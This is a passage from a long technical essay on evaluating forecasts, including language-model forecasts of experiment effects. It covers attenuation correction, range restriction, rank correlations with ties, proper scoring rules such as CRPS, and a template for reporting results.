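A user who will receive a language model's forecasts with all their random variation should set the forecasts' reliability to 1, because that variation is part of their quality. If the target's reliability is 0.5, the correction then raises an observed correlation of 0.35 to 0.50.

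The correction can give a correlation above 1, which is impossible. In an example from *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019), 488 schoolchildren answered two questionnaires on self-image. The scores correlated at 0.57 and had reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55, which gives a corrected correlation of 1.03. The reliabilities are estimates too, and Moss's method includes their uncertainty in the confidence interval. For a correlation of 0.20 and reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, each estimated from 100 people, the corrected correlation is 0.40 and the 95% interval runs from −0.16 to almost 1.

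Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found much worse cases. They compared two scores for how hard an image is for a model to learn, using about 500 images in each of 100 classes and averaging each score over two training runs. The corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1 in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. An estimated reliability can be just above zero by chance, and dividing by it gives a very large number. Li and Ni prove that, under fairly weak conditions, the expected squared error of the correction is infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate runs.

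They instead propose correcting the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals. They tested this in simulations where both quantities had a reliability of 0.2.

| Cases | True correlation | Squared error, uncorrected | Squared error, Li and Ni's rule | Runs left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
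| 50 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 86% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 12% |

The second row describes a very good forecaster who looks poor because of noise. The uncorrected correlation typically misses the true value of 0.8 by about 0.65, and the rule almost never corrects it. Since few trials compare close to 500 interventions, the correction is mainly useful for archives of many experiments.

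The corrected correlation also depends on which reliability the analyst chooses. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?* reports a correlation of 0.70 between attractiveness ratings of still and moving images. Correcting it with a reliability of 0.73 gives 0.96, while using 0.84 gives 0.83. In research on intelligence tests and job performance, many studies did not report a reliability. According to *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, Schmidt and Hunter took a value of 0.60 for job performance from the studies that did, which raises every correlation by 29%. Forecasts of experiments are easier to correct because trial reports normally include standard errors. But an analyst who forgot to account for the shared control group would divide by 0.71 instead of 0.82 and give a perfect forecaster a correlation of 1.15.

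Noise can raise a correlation if it affects both quantities in the same way. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that Spearman's formula is correct only when the errors are simple and unrelated to each other. In Li and Ni's data, the errors of two scores from the same training run correlated at 0.28, and in a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the measured correlation by 0.15. Forecasts of a trial could have this problem if the forecaster used a pilot sample whose participants were also included in the final result.

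### Range restriction

A correlation also falls when the true differences shrink, even if researchers measure them perfectly. Suppose each forecast is a straight-line function of the target plus an error:

f = a + b t + error

If the error has standard deviation s_e, the squared correlation is b² s_t² / (b² s_t² + s_e²). Now take a narrower set of targets, with u times the original spread, and leave the forecaster's errors as they were. The correlation becomes

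r_narrow = r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²)

A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.4/√0.52, or about 0.55, when the spread is halved, and to 0.32 when it is quartered. This effect, called range restriction, adds to the effect of noise. With a standard error equal to half the original spread, halving the spread would reduce the forecaster's observed correlation from 0.72 to 0.39.

Raw error would not change if the targets were less spread out, which is the strongest point in its favour here. R-squared, however, would fall. If b is 1 and the level is right, halving the spread lowers R-squared from 0.44 to −1.25, although the resulting correlation of 0.55 still shows that the forecasts contain information.

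*Beyond Correlation* (2024) examines range restriction in models that predict how people rate sound quality. The researchers found that both Pearson and Spearman correlations changed substantially when calculated within half or a quarter of the range of ratings. They propose an index based on the order of pairs for cases where the range is uncertain.

Universities have argued about the same problem for decades, because they can compare test scores with later grades only for the students they admitted. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* revives the psychologist Cyril Burt's complaint that it is a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it orders the students who passed it. Simulations in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) show that selecting on the outcome has a similar effect. *Predictive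 validities* (2009), however, objects to corrections that raised correlations for an American graduate admissions test from 0.24 to 0.38 and from 0.25 to 0.50. It argues that a test that predicts poorly among the students studied will probably also predict poorly among applicants, and that the corrected figures make the test look better than it is.

Forecasts of experiments should be judged on the set of options the user will choose from. If a health department has already settled on reminders, correcting the low correlation among reminders upwards would exaggerate how much the forecasts can help it.

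*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* reports lower correlations for GPT-4's forecasts on megastudies than over many survey experiments, where the correlation was 0.85 in the version by Hewitt and colleagues. Range restriction might explain the difference. If the effects within one megastudy were half as spread out as those in the survey archive, the formula would give a correlation of 0.63, and if they were a quarter as spread out, 0.37. Pooled human experts had similar correlations on the megastudies, which fits this explanation but would also fit noisier measurements or harder questions.

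The formula assumes that the forecaster is as sensitive to differences within an experiment as to differences between experiments. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* lists a straight-line relation and an even spread of errors as the formula's conditions, and adds that corrected correlations are usually less biased than uncorrected ones even when these conditions fail. But the assumption of equal sensitivity fails for the forecaster who knew the average effects of reminders and payments, 4 points apart, and slightly reversed the order within each type. That forecaster's pooled correlation was 0.84. Because the spread within a type is about half of the pooled spread, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.61 among reminders, but the actual correlation is −1.

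A proper test would use each megastudy's own forecasts and fit the line above separately within the megastudies and the survey archive, after allowing for noise in the measured effects. Similar slopes and errors in both would support range restriction as the explanation. A flatter slope within megastudies would mean that GPT-4 was worse at predicting the differences between similar interventions.

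### How many cases a correlation needs

Even without noise or a narrow range, a correlation from a few cases is very uncertain. The usual interval, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, transforms r, adds and subtracts a margin that depends on the number of cases n, and transforms back:

artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

| Independent cases | 95% interval for an observed r of 0.1 | 95% interval for an observed r of 0.5 |
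|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.43 to 0.58 | −0.02 to 0.81 |
| 30 | −0.27 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 100 | −0.10 to 0.29 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

With 15 treatments, an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true correlation of 0.58, which would be very useful for choosing between campaigns, but also with a negative one. A forecaster with a true correlation of 0.5 needs about 29 cases to have an 80% chance of a significant result. If noise limits the highest achievable correlation to 0.71, the forecaster needs about 61.

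The intervals are approximate for Spearman correlations, and too narrow if the cases are related. They also can't show which of two forecasters is better, because forecasters who predict the same outcomes often do well or badly on the same cases. The difference between their correlations can therefore be clear even when their separate intervals overlap.

### Thirty ventures and 23 evaluators

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested such differences directly by asking language models, managers and investors which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money in late 2025, and everyone saw the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Each of 19 language models compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and its ranking was based on how many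 times it picked each project. The 346 managers together covered the same comparisons, making three each, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest Spearman correlation with the money raised, 0.74. The best investor reached 0.45 and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. To compare two evaluators, Csaszar and colleagues drew 30 projects at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and calculated the difference between the evaluators' correlations on that sample. They did this 10,000 times, a procedure called bootstrapping, and used the spread of the differences to measure uncertainty.

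| Comparison | Difference in Spearman correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the managers | 0.55 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor | 0.29 | 0.063 |
| Best investor and the managers | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

Of the 253 pairs of evaluators, 96 differed significantly at the 90% level. About 25 would do so by chance if all the evaluators were equally good, so many of the differences are real. The tournament separated the strongest models from the weakest and from the managers, but it couldn't rank the strongest models against each other. The lead over the best investor is significant at the 90% level but not at the more usual 95%. The bootstrap accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of projects, and three investors are too few to represent investors in general.

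The managers were evidently better than chance at spotting the big successes, even though their correlation of 0.19 over 30 projects is indistinguishable from zero. Their five highest-ranked projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor and about 19% for random picks. Two projects account for 78% of the money raised by the actual top five, so nobody could exceed two thirds of that total without picking both. Five random picks would include both only about 2% of the time.

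A second sample of 26 projects gives some evidence on the effect of clustering. Eight of them raised less than $100, and 15% of pairs differed by $100 or less, compared with 5% in the first sample. Gemini's correlation fell to 0.63 and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.71 to 0.49. Csaszar and colleagues attribute the generally lower scores partly to this clustering. If the models order nearly equal pairs no better than chance, the share of pairs Gemini orders correctly should fall from 79% to about 76%, equivalent to a drop of roughly 0.06 in Spearman correlation. That is about half of Gemini's actual drop and much less than GPT-5 Mini's, but with so few projects, chance could account for the rest.

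### Forecasts that tie

Language models often answer with round numbers, so when targets cluster, many of their forecasts are identical. The Spearman correlation gives tied forecasts the average of the ranks they share. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, starts from pairs of cases. With C pairs in the right order and D in the wrong one, its usual version for tied data is

tau-b = (C − D) / √(pairs not tied in the forecasts × pairs not tied in the targets)

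Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs ranked in the right order. The evaluator has to decide whether a tie counts as wrong or half right, or is excluded. The next table applies these measures to the eight campaigns, listing the forecasts from the smallest true effect to the largest.

| Forecasts | Spearman | Tau-b | Pairs right, ties wrong | Pairs right, ties half | Pairs right, ties left out |
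|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined | undefined | 0% | 50% | undefined |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 25% | 63% | 100% |
| 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| No ties, three neighbouring pairs swapped | 0.93 | 0.79 | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The last two forecasters have almost the same Spearman correlation. The one who gave round numbers has the higher tau-b, and the rule for ties determines which has the higher pairwise accuracy. The second forecaster, who singles out one campaign and doesn't rank the other seven, gets a perfect pairwise score if tied pairs are excluded. Csaszar and colleagues excluded tied pairs, but ties were less of a problem there because the models had to choose a winner in every comparison.

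A model forced to choose between two options can still produce a tie if its answer changes with the order in which they are presented. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, asked models which of two research ideas would score higher on a given benchmark. They presented each of 869 test pairs in both orders and counted a prediction as correct only if the model picked the better idea both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The first and last columns below are their results, and the middle one is calculated from their counts.

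| Model | Inconsistent answers wrong | Inconsistent answers half right | Inconsistent answers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20% | 56% | 69% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61% | 67% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on idea pairs | 77% | 80% | 82% |

The small untrained model scores the same as GPT-5 when inconsistent answers are left out. But it answered consistently on only 29% of the pairs, against 89% for GPT-5, and Mule and colleagues warn against directly comparing the scores in the last column.

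They also ranked all the ideas for each benchmark by number of wins, dropping inconsistent comparisons and giving tied ideas the same rank. They point out that if a model's comparisons of four ideas were all inconsistent, every idea would have no wins and share first place. The model would then score 100% on picking the winner, because the best idea would be among those ranked first. Its ranks would differ from the true ones by 0, 1, 2 and 3, giving a root-mean-square error of 1.87. That is lower than the median of 1.96 for one of their trained models on benchmarks outside language processing.

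Mule and colleagues therefore counted winners only for benchmarks where a model assigned at least two different ranks, but they acknowledge that this may not be enough. On the same outside benchmarks, the untrained Qwen3-8B still picked the winner 38% of the time, more often than GPT-5 at low or medium effort. Splitting the credit between tied ideas would be stricter, and a model that ties all four ideas would then score 25%. Giving those four ideas their average rank of 2.5 would not fix the error measure, because the average is again the safest guess. The root-mean-square error would fall to 1.12, compared with 1.58 for a random order. The share of consistent answers shows the problem more directly, at 5% for the untrained model on those benchmarks and at least 77% for GPT-5.

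## Whether to report several measures or commit to one

In Mule and colleagues' tests, a model that tied every idea could score well on picking the winner and on rank error, and only the share of consistent answers showed the problem. People who favour reporting several measures expect this to happen often, because every measure misses some failure that another detects.

The forecasters for the eight vaccination campaigns illustrate the pattern. A always forecasts 3 points, B doubles every effect, C's forecasts vary little and in the wrong direction, and D's vary half as much as they should. B's forecasts are wrong in both level and spread, so the row on inflated effects uses B's forecasts minus 3 to correct the level.

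| Failure | Forecaster | MAE | R-squared | Correlation | Direction from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | A | missed (0.875) | caught (0) | undefined | missed (100%) |
| Wrong level | B | caught (3.0) | caught (−6.96) | missed (1) | missed (100%) |
| Inflated effects | B minus 3 | missed (0.875) | caught (0) | missed (1) | mostly missed (87.5%) |
| Differences too small | D | missed (0.44) | partly caught (0.75) | missed (1) | missed (100%) |
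| Reversed order | C | missed (0.96) | partly caught (−0.21) | caught (−1) | missed (100%) |
| Signs right by base rate | A to D | not tested | not tested | not tested | missed (100%) |

R-squared detects most of these failures but doesn't distinguish between them. A and the corrected B both have an MAE of 0.875 and an R-squared of 0, though A contains no information about individual campaigns and B ranks them perfectly. Only the correlation shows this difference. No measure in the table shows that the perfect scores for direction come from the base rate. To see that, a reader needs to know that all eight effects are positive.

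Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same case in *BITS* for data recorded at irregular intervals, such as hospital measurements. They trained every model to minimize MSE and point out that a model can have a low MSE while predicting nearly the same value for the whole forecast period. Their benchmark adds correlation, direction and other measures of pattern, which can rank the models differently from the error measures. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) similarly reports the error and calibration of probability forecasts, along with the returns from betting on them.

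### What forecasting studies report

Bao and colleagues scored ExAtlas and the methods they compared it with by sign match, MSE, MAE and Spearman correlation. On 59 findings from management and psychology, the ranking of two of the other methods depends on the measure. Simulating the participants with a language model gave the right sign more often than asking a model for the effect directly (81% against 71%) and had a higher Spearman correlation (0.61 against 0.35), but its MAE was larger (1.69 standard deviations against 1.29).

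Sign match hardly separates the methods on 531 education findings. ExAtlas scored 95.9% and a plain average of the nine nearest experiments scored 96.0%, a difference of one finding. Bao and colleagues call sign match a weak test here because the archive contains only statistically significant findings, most of them positive. Knowing the exact share of positive findings would help readers judge how weak the test is.

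They give 95% intervals for sign match but not for the correlations. By Fisher's formula, the correlation of 0.83 from 59 findings has a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.90, wider if findings from the same paper are related. They also keep each outcome on its own scale, so a treatment that reduces anxiety has a negative effect. Some of the correlation may therefore come from getting the sign right, as it did when half of the campaigns' effects were reversed.

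Shu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MM-FinEval*, had 19 models forecast 12 financial quantities from 2,045 earnings calls, in which executives present a company's results to investors. Their default measure is mean absolute error (MAE), but they add Pearson correlation and directional accuracy because they consider one measure insufficient. For example, the model Voxtral had the second-lowest MAE for abnormal returns (a stock's return minus the market's) because it often forecast values near zero, but it got the direction right in only 21% of cases. Many of its forecasts were probably exactly zero, and a forecast of zero counts as wrong because it has no sign.

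The lowest MAE for abnormal returns was 77% of the targets' standard deviation. A constant baseline would have an MAE of about 80% of the standard deviation if the returns were normally distributed, and less with the extreme values typical of stock returns. The best model may therefore have done no better than a constant, but Shu and colleagues don't report a constant's MAE.

Base rates matter even more for Shu and colleagues' results on direction. Several models scored 100% on volatility, the size of a stock's price swings, which can't be negative, as they note. For corporate bond returns, the best models' directional accuracy fell from 70–90% in 2019 to 30–40% in 2022. Shu and colleagues attribute this to more complex markets after the pandemic, but corporate bonds gained in 2019 and lost heavily in 2022, so a model that usually forecast a gain would also have become less accurate.

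Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, trained a small language model to forecast prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The model first reasons about how different groups would react to the news. The scaled error in the next table is the model's MAE divided by the MAE of a forecast that repeats the last price. Direction covers only cases where the price moved, and a forecast of no change counts as wrong. The correlation is between predicted and actual price changes.

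| Forecaster on Polymarket | Scaled error | Direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.999 | 67% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 34% | 0.26 |
| Copying the last price | 1 | 0% | undefined |

The reward Zhao and colleagues used in training helps explain the model's results. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward adds exp(−error) to a term that is 1 for the right direction and 0 otherwise. Prices run from 0 to 1, so reducing an error from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the error term by only about 0.01, while correcting the direction raises the direction term by 1. Unless the error term had a far larger weight, training mostly rewarded direction, the measure on which the model leads.

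On a second market, Kalshi, the trained model had a scaled error of 1.09 and a correlation of 0.02 but predicted the direction correctly 57% of the time. Because the correlation was so low, the 57% may mostly reflect how often prices fell.

In *Liquid Neural Network Models for Natural Gas Spot Price Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) report six measures but make Pearson correlation the primary one. They forecast daily percentage changes in the US gas price and argue that a single extreme day can dominate R-squared, root-mean-square error and MAE. Their concern is reasonable, but an extreme day can also distort a Pearson correlation, as D's misplaced decimal point did, so a Spearman correlation would address it better.

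Their results show how intervals can settle an apparent conflict between measures. Their best network had a correlation of 0.30, against 0.10 for a standard recurrent network, but the standard network was slightly better on direction (55% against 54%). That difference in direction means little, because the 95% intervals (51% to 60% and 46% to 60%) overlap almost completely. The best network's R-squared was 0.057, with an interval entirely above zero (0.015 to 0.084), so it predicted better than the mean would have. It also beat a linear regression with an R-squared of −91, but that was a weak baseline, because it fitted about 30 predictors to only 30 days at a time.

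| Study | Constant or naive baseline | Base rate for direction | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | No | No, but they warn that most effects are positive | Sign match only |
| Shu and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes, copying the last price | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, through R-squared | No, they compare with 50% | Yes |

All four studies report at least three measures, but none compares directional accuracy with the score a forecaster would get by always giving the more common answer. Readers need that comparison to interpret directional accuracy, and the additional measures did not supply it.

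### One number and several scores

Theory gives a reason to commit to one measure. Suppose a campaign has a 20% chance of raising vaccination by 10 percentage points and an 80% chance of lowering it by 1. A forecaster who knows these odds still has to choose which number to report.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (1.2) | 3.5 | 19.4 | 20% |
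| Median (−1) | 2.2 | 24.2 | 80% |

Whichever number the forecaster gives will score poorly on at least one measure, though the knowledge behind it is the same. Gneiting therefore accepts the common advice to use several measures, but only if they all reward the same summary of the forecaster's beliefs. When the measures in a contest reward different summaries, he wants the organizers to announce them in advance and let entrants submit a separate forecast for each. This would have helped entrants in the ViEWS contest, most of whom aimed for a low squared error and did badly on TADDA.

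Some measures are compatible in this sense. Write m for the mean outcome given everything the forecaster knows. Any forecast f that uses only this knowledge has the same covariance with the targets as with m, so over many cases

r(f, t) = r(f, m) × s_m / s_t

where s_m is the standard deviation of m. The Pearson correlation is therefore highest when f is m itself, or a rising straight-line function of it. Since m also minimizes squared error, a study can report MSE, R-squared and Pearson correlation for the same forecasts without putting the forecaster in a bind. MAE and directional accuracy go together too, because a forecast of the median minimizes absolute error and has the more likely sign. The conflict arises when a study mixes the two groups and the forecaster's uncertainty is skewed.

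### Choosing the flattering measure

Another objection to reporting six measures is that researchers can emphasize whichever one favours their method. Readers also have no overall conclusion when the measures disagree.

This can happen even when a paper prints every number. Zhao and colleagues' abstract reports state-of-the-art directional accuracy and correlation on Polymarket. The results table, but not the abstract, includes the scaled error of 0.999, practically the same as copying the last price, and the correlation of 0.02 on Kalshi.

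*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) measures how a similar choice, between ways of analysing an experiment, affects the reliability of the results. A language model proposed the analyses, and the researchers checked 2,000 intervals that should each contain the true effect with 95% probability. When they fixed the analysis before seeing the data, 94.9% of the intervals contained the true effect, compared with 92.0% when they reported the most significant analysis.

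Choosing which accuracy measure to report after seeing the results could make an unskilled forecaster look skilled, and the risk is greater when the measures agree less closely. If a forecaster with no skill faced five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would be significant 23% of the time. Measures of the same forecasts overlap, so the real figure is lower.

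Naming a primary measure in advance answers both objections if researchers choose it to suit the decision the forecasts will inform. A health department that will pick three of 16 campaigns should use the average effect of the chosen campaigns, or the regret. A department that will compare each campaign's effect with its cost should use squared error, and a team deciding whether a study is worth running needs the probability of a useful result. Researchers can still report other measures as secondary, as DellaVigna and Pope did when they added rank correlation to the measures in their plan.

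Knowing what decision a forecast will inform also helps in choosing between the two prediction-market models. Someone who needs the next price should prefer GPT-5.5, although its advantage over copying the last price is only 1.5%, while someone who needs only the direction of the price change should prefer the trained model.

Committing to a primary measure in advance has two limits. Users of a public benchmark make different decisions, so no one measure suits them all. The measure must also apply to the quantity the user needs. Li and Ji's prompt with the lowest error on survey answers usually increased the error on treatment effects, so committing in advance to error on survey answers would not have helped users who needed treatment effects.

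### Telling the model which number to give

If evaluators announce the measure, they can also ask for the kind of estimate that scores best on it. Wang and colleagues did this when they asked Claude for its median estimate of each gain and scored the answers by MAE. If evaluators ask only for "the effect", the model has to choose which kind of estimate to give.

Language models also tend by default to give their single most likely answer, which is the best choice for neither squared nor absolute error. A model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and *TRACT* (2025) explains that the standard way of generating text implicitly optimizes for an exact match with the target. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) notes that the most likely answer is the best one for that goal, rather than the mean or median. In the example above, a model that assigned the correct probabilities would tend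 to answer −1 even if the evaluator used squared error.

An evaluator can correct this by taking the mean or median of many answers to the same question, though this takes more computing (*RELISH*, 2026). The median is safer because a model occasionally produces an absurdly large number that distorts the mean. The spread of answers does not always represent well-founded uncertainty. *TRACT* reports that a model trained only to reproduce text can still have large errors after this correction.

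### Asking for a whole distribution

Gneiting prefers forecasts in the form of probability distributions. An evaluator can then calculate the mean, the median and the probability of any event from a single forecast, and score each with the measure that suits it.

Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about a campaign's true effect follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 1. The mean and median are both 3, and the probability of a positive effect is 99.9%. If the trial has a standard error of 1 point, its estimate has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 around 3, and the probability that it exceeds 1.96, the threshold for significance, is 77%. A single forecast of 3 would count only as a prediction of "significant" and would omit the nearly one-in-four chance that the trial finds no significant effect.

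The usual score for a full distribution is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) credits to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. Write F(z) for the forecast probability that the outcome is z or less, and y for the actual outcome. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

where 1{z ≥ y} is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each threshold z, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be z or less?", and the integral adds these up over all thresholds. Lower is better, and the score is in the units of the target.

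If a forecaster supplies n sample values x₁ to xₙ instead of a formula, the evaluator can estimate the score as in *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026):

CRPS ≈ (average distance from xᵢ to y) − ½ × (average distance between two different samples)

The CRPS rewards samples that are close to the outcome but gives some credit for spread. If all the samples are the same number, the spread term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error, as *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (2026) points out.

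For the campaign with a 20% chance of a 10-point gain, reporting the true odds gives an expected continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of 1.76, compared with 2.2 for the median alone and 3.52 for the mean alone. CRPS is strictly proper, which means that forecasters minimize their expected score only by reporting the distribution they believe. They no longer have to guess which summary the evaluator wants.

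The logarithmic score, which is based on the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper, but unlike CRPS it gives no credit for near misses. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) gives the example of 0999 and 1000, which differ in every digit but are almost equal.

### Distributions from language models

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked language models for probability distributions over 178 averages and other statistics, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. It divided each model's CRPS by that of a simple statistical estimate from five randomly drawn cases. A ratio above 1 means the model did worse than that estimate.

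| Model | Company finance | Health | Salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |

These results show that measures can also conflict when forecasts are distributions, though these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. On the health questions, o4-mini's central estimate was closer to the true value than the five-case estimate 74% of the time, yet its CRPS was 17% higher (worse). Occasional large misses, or overconfidence when it missed, would produce this combination.

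Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked eleven models for 90% intervals rather than full distributions. The questions covered 1,000 quantities in the news, such as the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. If the models judged their uncertainty correctly, about 90% of the outcomes would fall inside their intervals. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 79.1% did.

Coverage alone rewards very wide intervals, so Qin and Andriushchenko also calculate an interval score:

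score = width of the interval + (2/α) × distance of the outcome outside it

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. The formula is applied to logarithms because otherwise the questions with the largest numbers would dominate the average. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (74.6% against 75.3%) but a clearly better interval score, so its intervals were more informative.

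Such overconfidence makes some researchers reluctant to use a model's stated uncertainty. *LEAP* (2026) describes a system that takes the central estimate from a language model but sets the uncertainty by a fixed rule based on the type of evidence.

Because many systems still give only single numbers, *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) keeps a scaled absolute error as its main measure. It adds a supplementary comparison by CRPS, for which each method was run ten times and the ten answers were treated as a distribution. This is convenient, but a model that repeats the same answer then appears certain, regardless of the uncertainty it would report if prompted.

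### Clustered targets and distributional scores

Forecasting a distribution doesn't solve the problem of clustered targets. The interval from 1 to 5 contains all eight campaign effects, so a forecaster who gave that interval for every campaign would have perfect coverage without knowing anything about individual campaigns.

CRPS has the same weakness. Suppose the effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The next table gives the expected CRPS for a forecaster who knows only the effects' average and spread, and for one whose forecasts correlate with them at 0.5 and have the best level and spread.

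| Forecaster | Gives a single number | Gives a distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the average and spread | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

In both columns, the informed forecaster's score is only 13% lower, the same reduction that this correlation produces in root-mean-square error. CRPS therefore needs a baseline as much as MAE does, and that baseline has to be a distribution rather than a single number. A model can score 29% better than a constant forecast just by stating how much the effects usually vary. A forecaster who gives single numbers would need a correlation above 0.71 to beat someone who always gives the distribution of past effects.

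Energy forecasters already report distributional scores in this way. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026) scores forecasts of several quantiles (values that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability), expresses the result as an improvement on a benchmark model, and reports calibration and interval width separately. Renda and colleagues' ratios serve a similar purpose, but an estimate from five new cases is a harder baseline to beat than a constant because it contains information about each target.

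### A reporting template

The following template combines a primary measure with enough detail to interpret it. An abstract with room for one result should give the primary measure and the baseline's score on it, even if another measure looks better. Studies that collect only single-number forecasts can leave out the entries for distributions and probabilities.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
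| The decision that the forecasts serve, and a primary measure chosen before anyone sees the results | Researchers cannot pick the most flattering measure afterwards, and readers have a verdict if the measures conflict |
| The exact request: a mean, a median or a distribution, and whether for the true effect or the study's estimate | A good forecast of one quantity can score badly as a forecast of another |
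| The number of cases and of separate experiments | Effects from the same experiment are related, so they carry less information than the same number of independent cases |
| The targets' mean, standard deviation and typical standard error | Readers can see how tightly the targets cluster and how well a perfect forecaster could score |
| The rule for the sign of each effect | Arbitrary signs can create a high correlation |
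| The forecaster's error, the baseline's error and their ratio, with a baseline from past cases: the median for MAE, the mean for MSE, the whole distribution for CRPS | When targets cluster, a small error may require no knowledge of individual cases |
| Level bias and spread ratio | These distinguish forecasts that are too high overall from forecasts that exaggerate differences, and users can correct both |
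| The correlation within experiments, and separately the pooled correlation | A forecaster who knows only the average of each group can have a high pooled correlation |
| Four counts for direction: positive and negative forecasts, each split by the actual sign | Readers can work out the base rate and weigh missed benefits against missed harms |
| The Brier score for the stated probabilities of significance, next to that of always giving the base rate | A yes or no discards information, and the right answer depends heavily on sample size |
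| 95% intervals for the differences from the baseline and from rival forecasters, based on resampling whole experiments | Separate intervals cannot show which of two forecasters is better |
| Every forecast with its target | Users with a different decision can calculate the measure they need |
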